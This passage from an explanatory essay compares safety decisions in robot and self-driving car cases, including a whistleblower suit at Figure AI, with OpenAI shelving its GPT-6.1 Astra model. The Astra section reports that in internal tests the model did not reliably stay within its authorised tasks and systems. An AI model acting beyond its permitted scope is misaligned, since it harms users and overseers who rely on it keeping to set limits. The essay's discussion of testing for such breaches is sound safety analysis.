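A verdict might not settle whether the robots were too dangerous. California's whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting illegal conduct, so Gruendel could win even if his estimate of the danger was wrong. Figure could also win by showing that it had other grounds to dismiss him, even if he was right about the robots.

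The alleged test result would not settle it either, because it concerns how badly a robot could injure someone, not how often it would hit anyone. A fenced robot can be strong enough to kill and still be safe to work near. For a robot meant to share a room with people, the company would need evidence, and its head of safety would need to be able to check it and act on it. If the allegations are true, Gruendel held that job but could not block a decision.

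### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its language model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, roughly the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and made the decision before the public had access to the newer model. It gave up whatever that model would have earned, but it already had an earlier version to offer. Because the newer model was never publicly released, nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented.

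A language model, like a robot, may be able to do more than it is allowed to do. Even at a low rate, violations also add up over millions of tasks, as they do over a robot fleet's working hours.

The parallel between robots and software doesn't extend to containing harm. A robot arm's reach, speed and mass limit the harm it can do, so engineers can calculate a safe distance from it. No such distance exists for a program that can send messages or change files on distant computers. Braking in time keeps a wheeled robot from hurting anyone, but stopping a program doesn't restore a file it has already deleted.

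Software, however, is much quicker to test. If each task takes ten minutes, 500 copies of a model can finish 30,000 tasks in ten hours. If there are no breaches, that is enough to support a claim that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The test tasks must still resemble what customers will ask for, just as test aisles must resemble working ones.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | How the problem came to light | Reported harm | Safer option at the time |
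|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Fatal crash | One death | Two operators, lower speed, factory braking left on |
| Tesla | Regulator's questions | No known crashes | A full stop |
| Waymo | The company's monitoring, bus cameras, the press | No collisions linked to the fault | No driving at school pick-up and drop-off times |
| Figure AI | Former employee's lawsuit | Damaged refrigerator (alleged) | The original safety plan (alleged) |
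| GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own tests | None; not publicly released | The earlier model |

In the three car cases, Uber wanted fewer false alarms, Tesla probably wanted a smoother ride, and Waymo wanted its cars out of the way of buses. These aims are reasonable, and two of them have some safety value, which makes the resulting risk easier to overlook. None of the companies set out to make a car drive fast, so a review limited to features meant to increase speed would miss all three cases.

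The companies could also have chosen safer options without giving up much. Uber's option seems to have required the biggest sacrifice, because a second operator in every car would have limited the number of cars it could test. The picking robot's company therefore has reason to look for other options before it debates how much risk the extra picks justify.

The outcomes are a poor guide to how good the decisions were. Tesla deliberately let its cars break the law, and they apparently hit nobody. If one car's sensors had missed a pedestrian in front of it, the same decision would now look much worse.

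Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the risk. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened considered the city negligent for not taking it.

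It is fairer to judge each company by what it knew at the time. Uber does badly by this standard, since it had already caught operators using their phones and its operators regularly met pedestrians in the middle of the road. Waymo's original release is easier to defend than Uber's conduct. Its later refusal to stop operating during school hours is harder to defend, because by then it knew about the violations.

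The known cases are also a biased sample, because serious injuries are more likely to become public than uneventful releases. Suppose 1,000 companies release a fast policy and 20 of them have a serious injury. If 90% of the injuries but only 1% of the uneventful releases become public, outsiders hear about 18 releases with a serious injury and about 10 without one. They would conclude that almost two in three such releases lead to a serious injury, when the true share is 2%.

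Refusals are even less visible, because a company that holds a policy back has no accident to report and often has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is the only refusal among the five, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. When refusals go unpublished, outsiders don't find out about the injuries that caution prevented or the times when a company held back a policy that would have hurt nobody. The picking robot's company therefore can't learn from published cases how often a cautious decision turns out to be right.

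A company should keep every policy it refuses, along with the violation rate its engineers predicted for it. After the slower robots have worked for a year, the engineers can reconstruct the robots' encounters with people in simulation, run the refused policy through them and count the violations. The simulated workers won't react exactly as real ones would, but the count will give the company some evidence of whether it was right to refuse.
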